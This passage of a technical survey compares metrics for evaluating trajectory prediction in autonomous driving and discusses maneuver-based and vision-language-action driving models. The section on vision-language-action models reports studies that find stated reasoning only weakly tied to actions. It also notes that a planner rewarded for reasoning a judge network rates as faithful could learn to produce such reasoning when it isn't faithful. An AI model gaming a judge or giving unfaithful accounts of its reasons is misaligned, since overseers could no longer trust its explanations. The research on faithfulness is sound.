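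For example, the ego vehicle is driving straight through a crossroads when an oncoming car turns left across its path. Of the predictor's six guesses for the oncoming car, five go straight on, with a combined probability of 0.99. The sixth turns left, with a probability of 0.01, and ends 0.3 m from the car's true final position. The best-of-six error is therefore an excellent 0.3 m, even though a planner that relies on the most likely guess would drive into the turning car's path. The Brier-weighted score adds a penalty for the low probability of the best guess, giving 0.3 + (1 − 0.01)² ≈ 1.28.

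A second predictor might give the turn a probability of 0.7 but place its endpoint 1.0 m off. Its best-of-six error is worse than the first predictor's, but its Brier-weighted score is better, at 1.0 + 0.3² = 1.09. That ranking seems right. But if its turn had ended 1.3 m off, its score would be 1.39, and the first predictor would be ahead again despite having almost ruled out the turn. The penalty can't exceed 1, so even a probability of zero adds no more to the score than an extra metre of position error, and there is no deep reason for weighting the two this way.

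The negative log-likelihood, $-\log p(y)$, heavily penalizes a predictor that gave the true future a low probability density. Lower values are better. A probability of 0.7 for the right maneuver adds only 0.4 to the score, while 0.01 adds 4.6 and 0.0001 adds 9.2. The score also depends on the stated uncertainty around each position. Suppose a predictor gives a Gaussian distribution for a car's position along the road at one moment, and its prediction is 2 m off. It scores 2.9 if it stated a standard deviation of 1 m, and 2.2 if it stated 3 m. If the prediction had been exactly right, the scores would be 0.9 and 2.0. The score therefore rewards a predictor for stating about as much uncertainty as it really has, which displacement errors don't do.

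### The two main benchmarks

Models tested on Argoverse 2 predict six trajectories over 6 s. According to *HiMAP* (2026), the dataset has 199,908 scenes for training, 24,988 for validation and 24,984 for testing, and a case counts as a miss if the final error exceeds 2 m. By that limit, the prediction for the late-braking driver at the junction would be a miss, even though it got the maneuver right.

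*MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) compares single models, not ensembles, on the test set. It describes its own model as performing at the level of DeMo and DONUT, the strongest of the earlier models. The table lists four of those earlier models.

| Model | Final error, likeliest guess | Final error, best of six | Miss rate | Brier-weighted final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 4.39 m | 1.44 m | 15% | 1.98 |
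| QCNet | 4.30 m | 1.29 m | 16% | 1.91 |
| DeMo | 3.74 m | 1.17 m | 13% | 1.84 |
| DONUT | 4.06 m | 1.16 m | 14% | 1.79 |

The most likely predicted trajectory ends more than three times as far from the vehicle's actual final position as the best of six predictions. A planner that uses one trajectory per vehicle has to work with the most likely trajectory's 4 m error, because it can't know which prediction is best until the vehicle has moved.

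The last column also shows that the probabilities do little to identify the closest trajectory. DONUT's average penalty is 1.79 − 1.16 = 0.63, while a predictor that gave all six guesses the same probability would have a penalty of (5/6)² ≈ 0.69. This comparison partly understates DONUT's performance, because several guesses may describe the same maneuver with different timing, and the score penalizes doubt about timing in the same way as doubt about the maneuver. For example, if two guesses are right turns with a probability of 0.4 each, a right turn has a probability of 0.8, but the penalty is still (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 when one of them is the closest.

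Waymo's benchmark looks further ahead, to 8 s, and calculates its scores at 3, 5 and 8 s. Waymo withholds the true futures of the test vehicles and limits each team to a few submissions a month, which makes it hard to tune a model to the test. Its definition of a miss treats errors along the vehicle's direction of travel differently from errors to the side:

| Time | Limit to the side | Limit along the path |
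|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1 m | 2 m |
| 5 s | 1.8 m | 3.6 m |
| 8 s | 3 m | 6 m |

These limits apply to road users that start at more than 11 m/s. They shrink at lower starting speeds, to half for anyone slower than 1.4 m/s. The prediction for the late-braking car is a miss here too, since the car is 2.9 m from its predicted position after 3 s. At 8 s, however, a prediction can be 2.9 m to one side, most of a lane's width, and still count as correct. That may be a fair standard for predicting where a person will be in 8 s, but a low miss rate doesn't show that the predictions usually put a car in the right lane.

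Zhou and colleagues' one-at-a-time predictor has a miss rate of about 12% on Waymo's validation data. Differences between leading entries are small. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) reports that prediction error differs by less than 15 cm across the top 100 entries on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard, and by 8 cm across the top 20 on Waymo's.

### A maneuver category inside a trajectory score

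Waymo does not rank its leaderboard by any of these errors. It uses a form of mean average precision (mAP), a score borrowed from object detection, which brings maneuvers back in:

1. Sort the road users into eight groups by the shape of the path that each one really took: stationary, straight, straight-left, straight-right, left, right, left U-turn and right U-turn.
2. Mark each predicted trajectory as correct if it is within the limits for a miss, and as wrong otherwise. Only the most confident correct trajectory for each road user counts as a hit.
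3. Within each group, list all the trajectories in order of confidence. Go down the list, and at each point calculate the precision and recall so far.
4. Combine these into an average precision for each group, then take the plain average of the groups.

In an example from Waymo, four predictions have confidences of 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the one with 0.5 is correct. Precision is 0% after the first prediction and 50% after the second, where recall reaches 100%, so the average precision is 50%. If the correct prediction had ranked first, the average precision would be 100%, even with the same predicted positions. Confidence therefore affects average precision much more than it affects a best-of-six error, although only the ranking of the confidences counts.

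The grouping keeps common maneuvers from dominating the score. If 10 of 1,000 vehicles make a left U-turn and a predictor gets all ten wrong, its miss rate rises by one percentage point, but its mAP falls by an eighth of the maximum. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the paper that introduced the dataset, calls the groups "semantic driving behavior buckets". "Behavior" there means roughly what this text calls a maneuver.

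However, the groups describe only the geometry of the path. A car that waits for the ego vehicle and then turns right is in the same group as one that turns right in front of it. No group covers yielding or lane changes, and the predictor doesn't have to output a maneuver label. A good mAP suggests that a model handles turns as well as straight driving, but it is little evidence that the model predicts who goes first.

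The leaderboard uses a variant called Soft mAP, which ignores additional correct trajectories for the same vehicle instead of counting them as false positives, as ordinary mAP does. Zhou and colleagues' model scores 0.456 out of a possible 1 on the validation data.

### Scoring several vehicles at once

Joint scores require one predicted future to be right for every vehicle in it. Waymo's joint final error for $M$ road users is

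$$\text{minFDE}=\frac1M\min_i\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lVert\hat y^{\,i}_{j,T}-y_{j,T}\rVert$$

where $i$ runs over the predicted futures of the whole scene and $j$ over the road users. The minimum stands outside the sum, so all the positions have to come from the same future.

At the merge, suppose one predicted future puts car A 0.5 m from its true position and car B 8 m from its own, and another puts A 9 m off and B 0.5 m off. If each car could use its own best guess, the average error would be 0.5 m. The joint error, which scores both cars on the same future, is 4.25 m because neither future is close for both cars. The joint miss rate likewise counts a case as correct only if a single future has every vehicle within the limits. This is one reason the winner of Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge still missed in 38% of cases, though Waymo also picks the pairs in that test for their interesting interactions.

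Argoverse 2 also has a multi-agent version, where *SHARP* (2026) calls the predicted futures of a scene "worlds". On this version, *IMR* beat the previous best model by 0.06 in joint Brier-weighted error.

To calculate joint mAP, Waymo arbitrarily picks one vehicle in each pair and groups the pair by that vehicle's path. If one car turned left in front of another that went straight, the case may count as either "left" or "straight".

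Waymo also publishes an overlap rate, which measures how often the most confident prediction for each case has a predicted vehicle running into another predicted vehicle or any other object visible at the start. This measure can identify impossible forecasts, which distance errors can't, but a forecast without collisions can still be wrong about which car goes first.

### One metre along the lane, one metre across it

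A displacement error has no direction. Suppose a predictor expects a car in the ego vehicle's lane to be 30 m ahead, which is 1 m too far forward. The actual gap will be 29 m, and the ego vehicle does not need to drive any differently.

Suppose a car alongside is drifting towards the ego vehicle's lane. The predictor expects the car's side to stop at the lane line, but it comes 1 m further. If the ego vehicle is 1.8 m wide and drives in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, its side is 0.85 m from the line, so the cars collide. If the predictor instead expects the car to come 1 m over the line and it stops at the line, the result is some unnecessary braking. ADE and FDE would treat the two predictions as equally good because both errors are 1 m.

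Zhan and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic Prediction from Planning Perspective* (2018) that researchers should also judge predictions by their consequences for the plan. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, made a similar case and proposed a score that builds knowledge of the planner into the existing error measures. One simple way to do this is to multiply each error by a weight:

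$$\text{score}=\sum_i w_i\,\lVert\hat y_i-y_i\rVert$$

where $w_i$ is how much the cost of the ego vehicle's plan changes for each metre that road user $i$ moves. If the weight is 0.1 for the car ahead and 5 for the car alongside (invented figures), a 1 m error costs 0.1 in the first case and 5 in the second.

In *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021), Ivanovic and Pavone report that their scores captured such differences in outcome and estimated closed-loop performance better than the usual scores, both in simulation and on real driving data. But these weights are specific to one planner, so a ranking of predictors may not hold for a company that uses a different planner. The weights also depend on where one measures the sensitivity. If the forecast wrongly keeps a car far away, moving the forecast by a metre hardly changes the plan, so the most dangerous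 error could get almost no weight.

The score is also limited because it comes from a recording. The recorded drivers reacted to the car that made the recording, not to what the ego vehicle would have done with these predictions.

### Predictions of other vehicles, tested by driving

Scoring predictions against recordings is open-loop evaluation. In closed-loop evaluation, a planner uses the predictions, the ego vehicle moves, and researchers score the drive.

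In an influential early comparison, *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran eight predictors in a traffic simulator, from constant velocity to neural networks, each with a simple planner and a sophisticated one. Each experiment tested every predictor in 50 scenarios with a 50 m path. The driving score combined safety (how rarely the ego vehicle came within 1 m of another road user), speed and smoothness. They trained the predictors on recordings from the same simulator, so unfamiliar data can't explain the results.

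ADE measured on the recordings had no significant correlation with the driving score. With the sophisticated planner, larger errors seemed to go with better driving, but Tran and colleagues rejected this pattern as unreliable. The best-of-six error correlated somewhat better with the driving score, but not consistently. ADE measured during the drives, however, correlated strongly with the driving score for both planners.

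The difference arises because predictions affect how the ego vehicle drives, which in turn affects what other road users do. If a predictor predicts that everyone will push ahead, the ego vehicle hangs back, and then the others do push ahead. A recording in which the ego vehicle went first contains no such response. Tran and colleagues attribute 77% of the mismatch between ADE and driving to this effect with the simple planner, and 70% with the sophisticated one. Counting only the road users that could affect the ego vehicle's plan improved the correlation coefficient by 0.17 and 0.20, much less than the 0.77 and 1.16 gained by measuring errors during the drive.

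They found that computing time also mattered. The sophisticated planner calls the predictor many times before each decision, so a slow predictor results in a poor plan. The table gives driving scores with that planner, first in real time and then with the simulator slowed to a thirtieth of real time.

| Predictor | Time per prediction | Score, real time | Score, slowed simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
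| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| HiVT, a transformer | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours, with social context | 248 ms | 0.530 | 0.677 |

With more computing time, most of the networks score nearly as well as the simplest predictor, and the LSTM scores slightly better. Faster hardware would presumably have the same effect, so the real-time scores don't show that neural networks will always do worse. The correlation is also based on only eight predictors, and the simulated drivers follow the simulator's own motion model.

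Bouzidi and colleagues repeated the test with newer predictors and real recorded scenes. They picked 50 interactive scenes, each 15 s long, in which the ego vehicle and another road user were due at the same point within 3 s of each other. One planner used only the most likely trajectory for each vehicle, and the other accounted for several. The driving score ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene where the ego vehicle causes a collision.

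| Predictor | Final error on recordings, best of six | Driving score, one-trajectory planner | Driving score, several-trajectory planner | Collisions, several-trajectory planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded future itself | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 | 2% |
| Wayformer | 1.07 m | 0.654 | 0.837 | 6% |
| Autobot | 1.27 m | 0.585 | 0.790 | 8% |
| MTR | 1.31 m | 0.697 | 0.818 | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 1.40 m | 0.697 | 0.850 | 2% |
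| Laws of motion only | 2.60 m or more | 0.697 | 0.748 | 4% |

MTR-Mini, a version of MTR with 86% fewer parameters, ranked fifth of the six learned models by average error on recordings but first in driving. With the one-trajectory planner, extrapolating from the laws of motion worked as well as using the best network. That planner still had collisions in 12% of scenes when given perfect predictions, so the planner itself caused much of the danger.

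Prediction accuracy did matter up to a point. The several-trajectory planner clearly drove worst with the crudest predictor, and it kept performing well as long as the average error during the drive stayed below about 1.3 m. Bouzidi and colleagues blame Autobot's poor result with the one-trajectory planner on predictions that jumped from one moment to the next, which forced the planner to keep changing course. Tran and colleagues had found only a weak link between such jumps and driving performance.

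The collision rates are imprecise because they come from only 50 scenes, so 2% is one collision and 8% is four. The other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and could not react to the ego vehicle, so the test also leaves out part of the effect that Tran and colleagues thought most important.

### Scores for the ego vehicle's own path

Many papers use the same distance formulas to score the path that a system plans for the ego vehicle. The error is then the distance between the planned path and the path a human driver took in the same place. A planned path can be far from the human's and still be safe, for instance because it changes lanes a little later, so the results below don't carry over directly to forecasts of other vehicles.

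*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for systems tested both open-loop and closed-loop. The closed-loop results came from Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in a simulator with reactive traffic. For seven systems, the paper compared the distance from the human path with the driving score. UniAD had the smallest distance, 0.73 m, but the second-worst driving score, 37.7 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had a distance of 0.92 m and the best driving score, 65.9. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but the seven pairs it lists give about −0.14. With so few systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

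They then looked at NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that scores a planned 4 s path by rules instead of by distance from the human:

$$\text{PDMS}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,TTC+2\,C+5\,EP}{12}$$

$NC$ stands for causing no collision, $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area, $TTC$ for keeping enough time to collision, $C$ for comfort and $EP$ for progress along the route. $NC$ and $DAC$ multiply the other terms, so a path that leaves the drivable area scores zero no matter how smooth it is.

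Across eight systems, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score (p = 0.002). The rankings still differed in places, with SafeDrive third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving, and DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 swapping first and second place. Of the score's components, progress had the strongest correlation with closed-loop driving, at 0.83, while collision avoidance had a correlation of only 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, so this component does little to distinguish them.

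Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's fall to excessive caution, since it had the best safety scores and Bench2Drive can penalise slow driving, but their own data make this doubtful. SafeDrive scored higher on progress than both systems that overtook it, and the scoring rules used for these eight systems count slow driving separately. The fall may also be partly due to chance, because the same system's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs. The correlation of 0.90 is encouraging, but it is based on eight systems with different sensors, networks and training data.

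*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) shows more directly what distance-based scores can miss. It compares two versions of a network that predicts the ego vehicle's path. One learned only from recordings. The other also drove in simulation for 2 s at a time, drifted slightly off course because of its own errors, and learned to return to the recorded path. Each version was then tested in 6 s drives among replayed traffic. The table gives the share of drives with a collision.

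| Data and time between new predictions | Trained on recordings | Trained in closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, 6 s (no update) | 2.98% | 2.91% |
| nuScenes, 1 s | 2.74% | 2.00% |
| Frankfurt intersection, 6 s (no update) | 1.43% | 1.31% |
| Frankfurt intersection, 1 s | 10.13% | 2.08% |

When the predictions were not updated, the two versions performed almost the same. With a new prediction every second, closed-loop training reduced collisions by 27% on nuScenes and by 79% at the busy intersection. On nuScenes, the distance from the human path was the same for both versions throughout, so a leaderboard based on distance would have ranked them equally. Yadav and Meisen also used traffic that did not react in these tests, so that both versions would face identical conditions.

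### Why cheap scores survive

In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of systems that learn to plan, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude that displacement errors alone are limited evidence of safe driving. They acknowledge that people keep using these metrics because they are easy to reproduce and to apply to large datasets.

An engineer who changes one part of a predictor can rerun an open-loop test quickly and with repeatable results. Closed-loop evaluation can take hours for each model, and a 5-point variation between runs would hide most small improvements. Open-loop tests can also cover more scenes. The Argoverse 2 test set has almost 25,000, compared with the roughly 50 that Bouzidi and colleagues drove, so it may contain hundreds of examples of a rare maneuver that never occurs in the smaller set.

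Open-loop tests also use real people's reactions. A closed-loop simulator has to model how other drivers react, or replay their recorded movements regardless of what the ego vehicle does. If the simulated drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, a reckless planner will score well.

It is unclear how well a model's errors on recordings predict how well it will drive, even among versions of one design. When Baniodeh and colleagues enlarged one kind of model, its errors on recordings and its failures in simulated driving both fell. But in Bouzidi and colleagues' tests, MTR-Mini had a larger error on recordings than MTR and still led to better driving with the several-trajectory planner. The results may differ partly because Baniodeh and colleagues' models drove the ego vehicle themselves, while Bouzidi and colleagues' models passed their predictions to a separate planner. Errors on recordings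 can still help a team rule out the crudest predictors, at least for a planner that prepares for several futures. A difference of a few centimetres is very little evidence of better driving, even between two sizes of the same network, and the team would do better to test both in driving with the planner it intends to use.

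## Models that combine the levels

Two ordinary right turns can put a car in positions 3 m apart after 4 s, so a planner needs to know which maneuver is likely and also what range of trajectories it allows. Probability theory combines the two:

$$p(Y\mid X)=\sum_m P(m\mid X)\,p(Y\mid m,X)$$

Here $X$ is everything the ego vehicle has observed, $m$ is a maneuver and $Y$ is a trajectory. For each maneuver, the model multiplies the maneuver's probability by the probability of the trajectory given that maneuver, and then adds up the results. Driver traits $\theta$ add an outer sum:

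$$p(Y\mid X)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid X)\sum_m P(m\mid\theta,X)\,p(Y\mid m,\theta,X)$$

In the junction example, the approaching car has its right indicator on and a 0.92 probability of turning. Suppose that 70% of drivers brake for a turn at once and 30% wait a second (figures invented for illustration). The formula then gives:

| Future | Probability | Position after 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Turns right, brakes at once | 0.64 | 7.7 m before the junction |
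| Turns right, brakes 1 s later | 0.28 | 4.7 m before the junction |
| Goes straight on | 0.08 | 6 m past the junction |

Suppose the car is still travelling at 14 m/s one second later. A driver who had braked at once would be down to 12.3 m/s, which rules out the top row. Rescaling the other two rows to sum to 1 gives a 0.78 probability of a turn. A model that assumed all turning drivers brake at once would have reduced that probability almost to zero. If this driver were already known to always brake late, the steady speed would not be evidence for or against a turn, and the probability would stay at 0.92. An estimate of driving style can therefore change what a car's motion implies about its next maneuver.

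In a merge, traits also affect the maneuver probability, because a cooperative driver is more likely to make room. The outer sum usually has only one term, since almost all trait models keep a single value per driver.

### Named maneuvers

The main designs differ in what they use for $m$. Deo and Trivedi (2018), in *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, used the six-entry highway list described earlier, which pairs lateral actions with normal driving or braking. Their network works as follows:

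1. An LSTM summarises the last 3 s of motion of the target vehicle and of its neighbours up to 27 m ahead or behind, in the same lane and the two adjacent ones.
2. The network arranges the neighbours' summaries in a grid that matches their positions on the road, and condenses the grid with convolutional filters, which are also common in image recognition.
3. It uses the result to compute a probability for each of the six maneuvers.
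4. A second LSTM, the decoder, runs once for each maneuver, with a code for that maneuver added to its input. Each run outputs a Gaussian distribution over the car's position at every time step for the next 5 s.

Ideally, training would maximise the whole sum over maneuvers. But each recording contains only the maneuver that the driver actually made, so Deo and Trivedi minimise

$$-\log P(m_{\text{true}}\mid X)-\log p(Y\mid m_{\text{true}},X)$$

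This resembles winner-take-all training, except that a label picks the trajectory to correct, whatever its distance from the recorded one.

They compared this network with a version that had no maneuver classes and output a single Gaussian at each step. Both used NGSIM recordings from two US highways. Lower values are better in every row.

| | Without maneuver classes | With maneuver classes |
|---|---|---|
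| Position error (root mean square) after 1 s | 0.61 m | 0.62 m |
| Position error after 5 s | 4.37 m | 4.52 m |
| Negative log-likelihood after 1 s | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Negative log-likelihood after 5 s | 4.51 | 4.22 |

The maneuver classes slightly increased the position error but clearly improved the likelihood. Deo and Trivedi calculated the position error from the most probable maneuver only, so choosing the wrong maneuver could produce a large error, while the version without classes could reduce its error by averaging over maneuvers. The likelihood takes all six maneuvers into account. An improvement of 0.29 means that the network typically gave the car's true position a probability density about a third higher. The likelihood matters more than the position error to a planner that prepares for several futures.

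In a companion paper, *Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction of Surrounding Vehicles with Maneuver based LSTMs* (2018), the same researchers found that maneuver classes reduced the position error of a slightly different network. The error fell much further when they gave the decoder the true maneuver instead of the predicted one. They concluded that better maneuver recognition would make the predicted trajectories more accurate, but this test probably overstates the possible gain. A car counts as braking if its average speed over the next 5 s is below 80% of its current speed. For a car travelling at 20 m/s, the true label "braking" therefore means that it will cover less than 80 m in that time, which no classifier could know for certain in advance.

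Named maneuvers are the easiest design to interpret, because each trajectory comes with a label and a probability, but they cover the possible futures poorly. This list has no turns, and one class can contain quite different futures. A driver moving into the left lane might enter the gap ahead of a car in that lane or the gap behind it, so a single Gaussian for "change left" could be centred on the car itself.

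### End points on the map

*TNT* (2020), from Waymo and Google, replaces the named maneuver with a target, the place where the vehicle will be at the end of the prediction horizon. It splits the uncertainty into where the driver is heading and how the driver will get there, and handles them in three stages:

1. The software places about 1,000 candidate points along the centrelines of nearby lanes. A network gives each point a probability and a small position correction, and keeps the best 50.
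2. A second network draws one trajectory to each of the 50 points.
3. A third network scores the complete trajectories. The software removes near-duplicates and keeps six.

Each stage can be tested separately. On the first Argoverse dataset, with a 3 s horizon, all 50 candidate end points were more than 2 m from the true end point in only 2.7% of cases. Keeping just six points straight after the first stage raised this miss rate to 21.6%, while scoring complete trajectories before choosing six raised it only to 9.3%. The candidates were therefore good, and much of the difficulty was in choosing among them.

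The best-of-six final error was 1.55 m with the points spaced 5 m apart and 1.29 m with them 1 m apart. A spacing of 0.5 m did not reduce the error further. The anchor-based MultiPath, with the same map encoder, had a final error of 1.68 m.

One trajectory per target was also nearly enough. Drawing ten per target reduced the average error only from 0.73 m to 0.71 m. That result may not hold for longer horizons. In 8 s, a driver could reach the same point by turning into a side road immediately or by waiting for a pedestrian and then turning, and the ego vehicle would meet the car at a different time in each case. *TNT* suggests predicting intermediate targets for long horizons.

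Targets cover more than a short list of maneuvers, and software can convert them into maneuvers by looking them up on the map. For example, adding the probabilities of all the points in the side road gives the probability of a right turn. This works only if the horizon is long enough for the car to reach the side road, which takes just over 5 s in the junction example.

Because gaps in traffic move, a target on the map also doesn't identify which one a car will enter, whereas the insertion areas of Hu and colleagues do.

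The assumption that vehicles stay close to lanes limits coverage the most, because a delivery van turning into a private driveway, for example, may end up several metres from any centreline. For pedestrians, *TNT* instead uses a grid of points around the person, which worked much better than points taken from the map.

### Intentions without names

MTR, the 2022 model with 64 candidate trajectories, takes its end points from recordings instead of the map. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement*, describe the method:

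1. Before training, K-means clustering groups the end points of recorded trajectories, measured relative to each vehicle's starting position and heading. The 64 cluster centres become "intention points".
2. The network turns each point into a query, a set of learned numbers that it uses to look for relevant information about the road and other road users.
3. Each query produces a trajectory. Over six rounds, the network collects the parts of the map closest to that trajectory and uses them to refine it.
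4. The software keeps six trajectories whose end points are at least 2.5 m apart.

Training corrects the query whose intention point is closest to the recorded end point. Each query is therefore always trained on end points in the same region, even when its current trajectory is poor.

Shi and colleagues compared these queries with six that started without any assigned location. With a simple decoder and a fifth of the training data, intention points raised mean average precision (mAP) on Waymo's data from 0.263 to 0.306 and reduced the miss rate from 21.3% to 18.5%. Some of the gain may come from having more queries, since their standard setting uses 64 rather than six.

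A version of MTR with only six queries and ordinary winner-take-all training had a smaller final error than the standard version, 1.04 m against 1.23 m, but a much lower mAP, 0.325 against 0.416. Fixed regions seem to help the network rank its trajectories, though it can place them more accurately with free queries.

The intention points need no list of maneuvers and no lane centrelines, so they can represent driveways and parking spaces if the recordings contain enough of them. However, they are harder to interpret than named maneuvers. *Transfer Learning Study of Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Predictions* (2024) describes each point as an "implicit motion mode". A point 40 m ahead and 6 m to the left might represent a lane change on one road and an ordinary left-hand bend on another. Engineers can still work out the maneuver by comparing the finished trajectory with the map. Models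 that represent intentions only as hidden variables are even harder to interpret. *TNT* notes that estimating, for example, the probability of a left turn often requires drawing many samples from such models.

### How early errors remove the right answer

All three designs have the same weakness as maneuver classifiers. If an option is missing from the list, it has no term in the sum, and the decoder cannot add it back. If the list includes the right option in 90% of cases, even a perfect decoder fails in the other 10%, unless a trajectory for a wrong option happens to pass close to the true one.

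A missing option can be hard to notice because the resulting trajectories look normal. During training, the second stage of *TNT* receives the true end point, and the decoder in Deo and Trivedi's companion paper receives the true maneuver, so neither learns to handle a wrong one. Given a wrong end point, *TNT*'s second stage produces a smooth path to it. The scoring stage can reject a target that would require an unlikely path, but it can only choose among the targets that remain.

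MTR is less rigid because its trajectories can end some distance from their intention points. Even so, Shi and colleagues found that the miss rate rose sharply when they used fewer of these fixed points, because a few points could not cover all possible motions. Missing goals also matter outside benchmarks. The software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

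Adding options reduces the problem but takes more computing time, and the software must still shorten the list before passing it to a planner. An extra constant-velocity mode, like the one in Wang's network, covers drivers who keep the same speed and direction, but not a van turning into a driveway.

### Forecasts inside end-to-end systems

End-to-end systems can keep explicit predictions of other road users. Guan and colleagues describe UniAD as a single network that combines detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, all trained to support the final plan. Waymo's decoder, described earlier, is another example.

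Other systems represent the future in forms that are harder to compare with a real car's track. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (Cho, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes FSDrive, which generates an image of the coming scene, and LCDrive, which uses latent representations of futures that depend on the ego vehicle's action.

Vision-language-action (VLA) models add driving to a network that already processes images and text. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) divides them into those in which a single network produces both the text and the action, and those in which a slower language model guides a faster planner. In the second group, for example, DriveVLM writes out a decision and a conventional planner computes the path.

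Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 generate one sentence stating a decision and its cause, such as stopping for a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and then a path. AutoVLA generates a longer chain of reasoning. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene and recommends an action before it plans.

Such a sentence describes the ego vehicle's own maneuver. "Slow down for the merging car" implies a forecast that the other car will merge, but it gives no probability, time or position for the merge, and no speed for the ego vehicle. Cho and colleagues show two scenes in which the same reasoning is correct but the safe speeds differ, so using the speed from one scene in the other could cause a collision.

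### Does the stated reason govern the path?

These models have the same structure as the maneuver formula, with a text $c$ in place of the maneuver. The network generates $c$ from the scene $x$, then generates the ego vehicle's path from both, but it can ignore the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, explains that models tend to go straight from images to a path because this is easier than writing out reasoning and then following it. In some designs, the text and the path come from the same visual features, and the path does not depend on the text.

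Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested AutoVLA, ORION and the two Alpamayo models by editing their reasoning. They kept the images the same and changed the decision in the text, for example from moving left around a truck to moving right. They then measured how far the path moved. Because any change of wording can shift the output a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

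$$\Delta=D(a_{\text{edited}},a_{\text{original}})-D(a_{\text{paraphrased}},a_{\text{original}})$$

Here $a$ is the path generated with each version of the text, and $D$ is the distance between two paths. Changing the meaning of the text moved the paths much less than blanking out the cameras did, across the models and benchmarks they tested. In a second test, they removed the object named in the reasoning from the images and ran the models again from the start. They conclude from both tests that the stated reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving.

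Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so an effect that is small by comparison can still matter. A weak response to edited text can also be desirable. If the text wrongly describes the road as clear while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should follow the cameras. But then a passenger or investigator cannot treat the text as the reason for what the car did.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports on another set of tests, VLADriveBench, which ran ORION and two Alpamayo models in a driving simulator. The tests found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning influenced its actions, while ORION's did not. This may be because ORION's planner receives an internal summary instead of the written text. The Alpamayo result is compatible with that of Manalu and colleagues if the influence is small, and small changes of path can also add up over a simulated drive.

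Agreement between a model's stated reasoning and its predicted path is easier to measure than the reasoning's influence on the path. Cho and colleagues extracted maneuvers such as "stop" and "decelerate" from each model's reasoning and compared them with the maneuvers in its predicted path. Alpamayo-1.5 had an F1 score of 52% or 56%, depending on how it generated the path, and their own model, GroundAct, had 68%. High agreement would not prove that the reasoning caused the path, since a network could derive both from the same images.

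GroundAct connects its reasoning to the path more directly. When the reasoning text mentions a road user, it includes a reference to the network's internal record of that road user's position and motion. The network predicts the clearance between its draft path and each road user mentioned, and corrects the path if it predicts an overlap.

Cho and colleagues tested whether these references matter by removing or replacing them. The table shows how many percentage points the collision rate rose on high-risk scenes and on scenes unlike the training data.

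| Road users considered in the correction | High-risk scenes | Unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | +4.5 | +7.0 |
| A similar but irrelevant one | +3.2 | +7.7 |
| The nearest one | +1.4 | +2.6 |
| The one with the highest predicted risk | +1.3 | +1.5 |

The references clearly affect the path. But choosing the nearest or riskiest road user gives most of the benefit, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that using the reasoning to choose is safer.

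Training might strengthen the connection. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) trains a planner on about 100,000 driving scenarios. The planner receives two equally weighted rewards, one for an accurate path and one for reasoning that a separate network rates as faithful. However, the planner could learn to produce reasoning that the network rates as faithful even when it isn't.

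Speed is another obstacle. GroundAct takes 1.1 s per plan on a data-centre processor, before any optimisation, and a car at 14 m/s travels 15 m in that time. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* warns that faster designs may preserve the driving improvement from training on written reasoning but not the faithfulness of that reasoning.

### Keeping or dropping the forecast

The main argument for dropping explicit forecasts is that they lose information. Guan and colleagues note that a separate predictor may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use well, and that the planner may work from a delayed and simplified version of the scene. For example, a forecast of six trajectories with probabilities does not show that a driver is looking at a phone. A network that works directly from camera images could use that cue if it learned to recognise it. Mozaffari and colleagues make a similar point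 about raw sensor data, which contains everything the car has observed but takes more computation to process. They suggest that detection and prediction could share parts of one network to reduce this computation.

The main argument for keeping forecasts is that engineers can check them. If the ego vehicle waits at the junction and its network outputs only the vehicle's own path, engineers cannot tell whether it is waiting because the network predicted that the approaching car would go straight on or because it would wait for any car. With an explicit forecast, they can compare the predicted position with the real one 4 s later, even on drives where nothing goes wrong. A separate safety check can also compare the forecast with the planned path before the ego vehicle moves. Guan and colleagues likewise favour separate modules in this respect because their failures are relatively easy to interpret.

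A forecast explains the plan only if the planner uses it. In a jointly trained network, the planner may rely on hidden features instead of the forecast, just as a VLA model's actions may not depend on the text it generates. Engineers could test for this as Manalu and colleagues tested reasoning, by editing the forecast and measuring how far the planned path moves.

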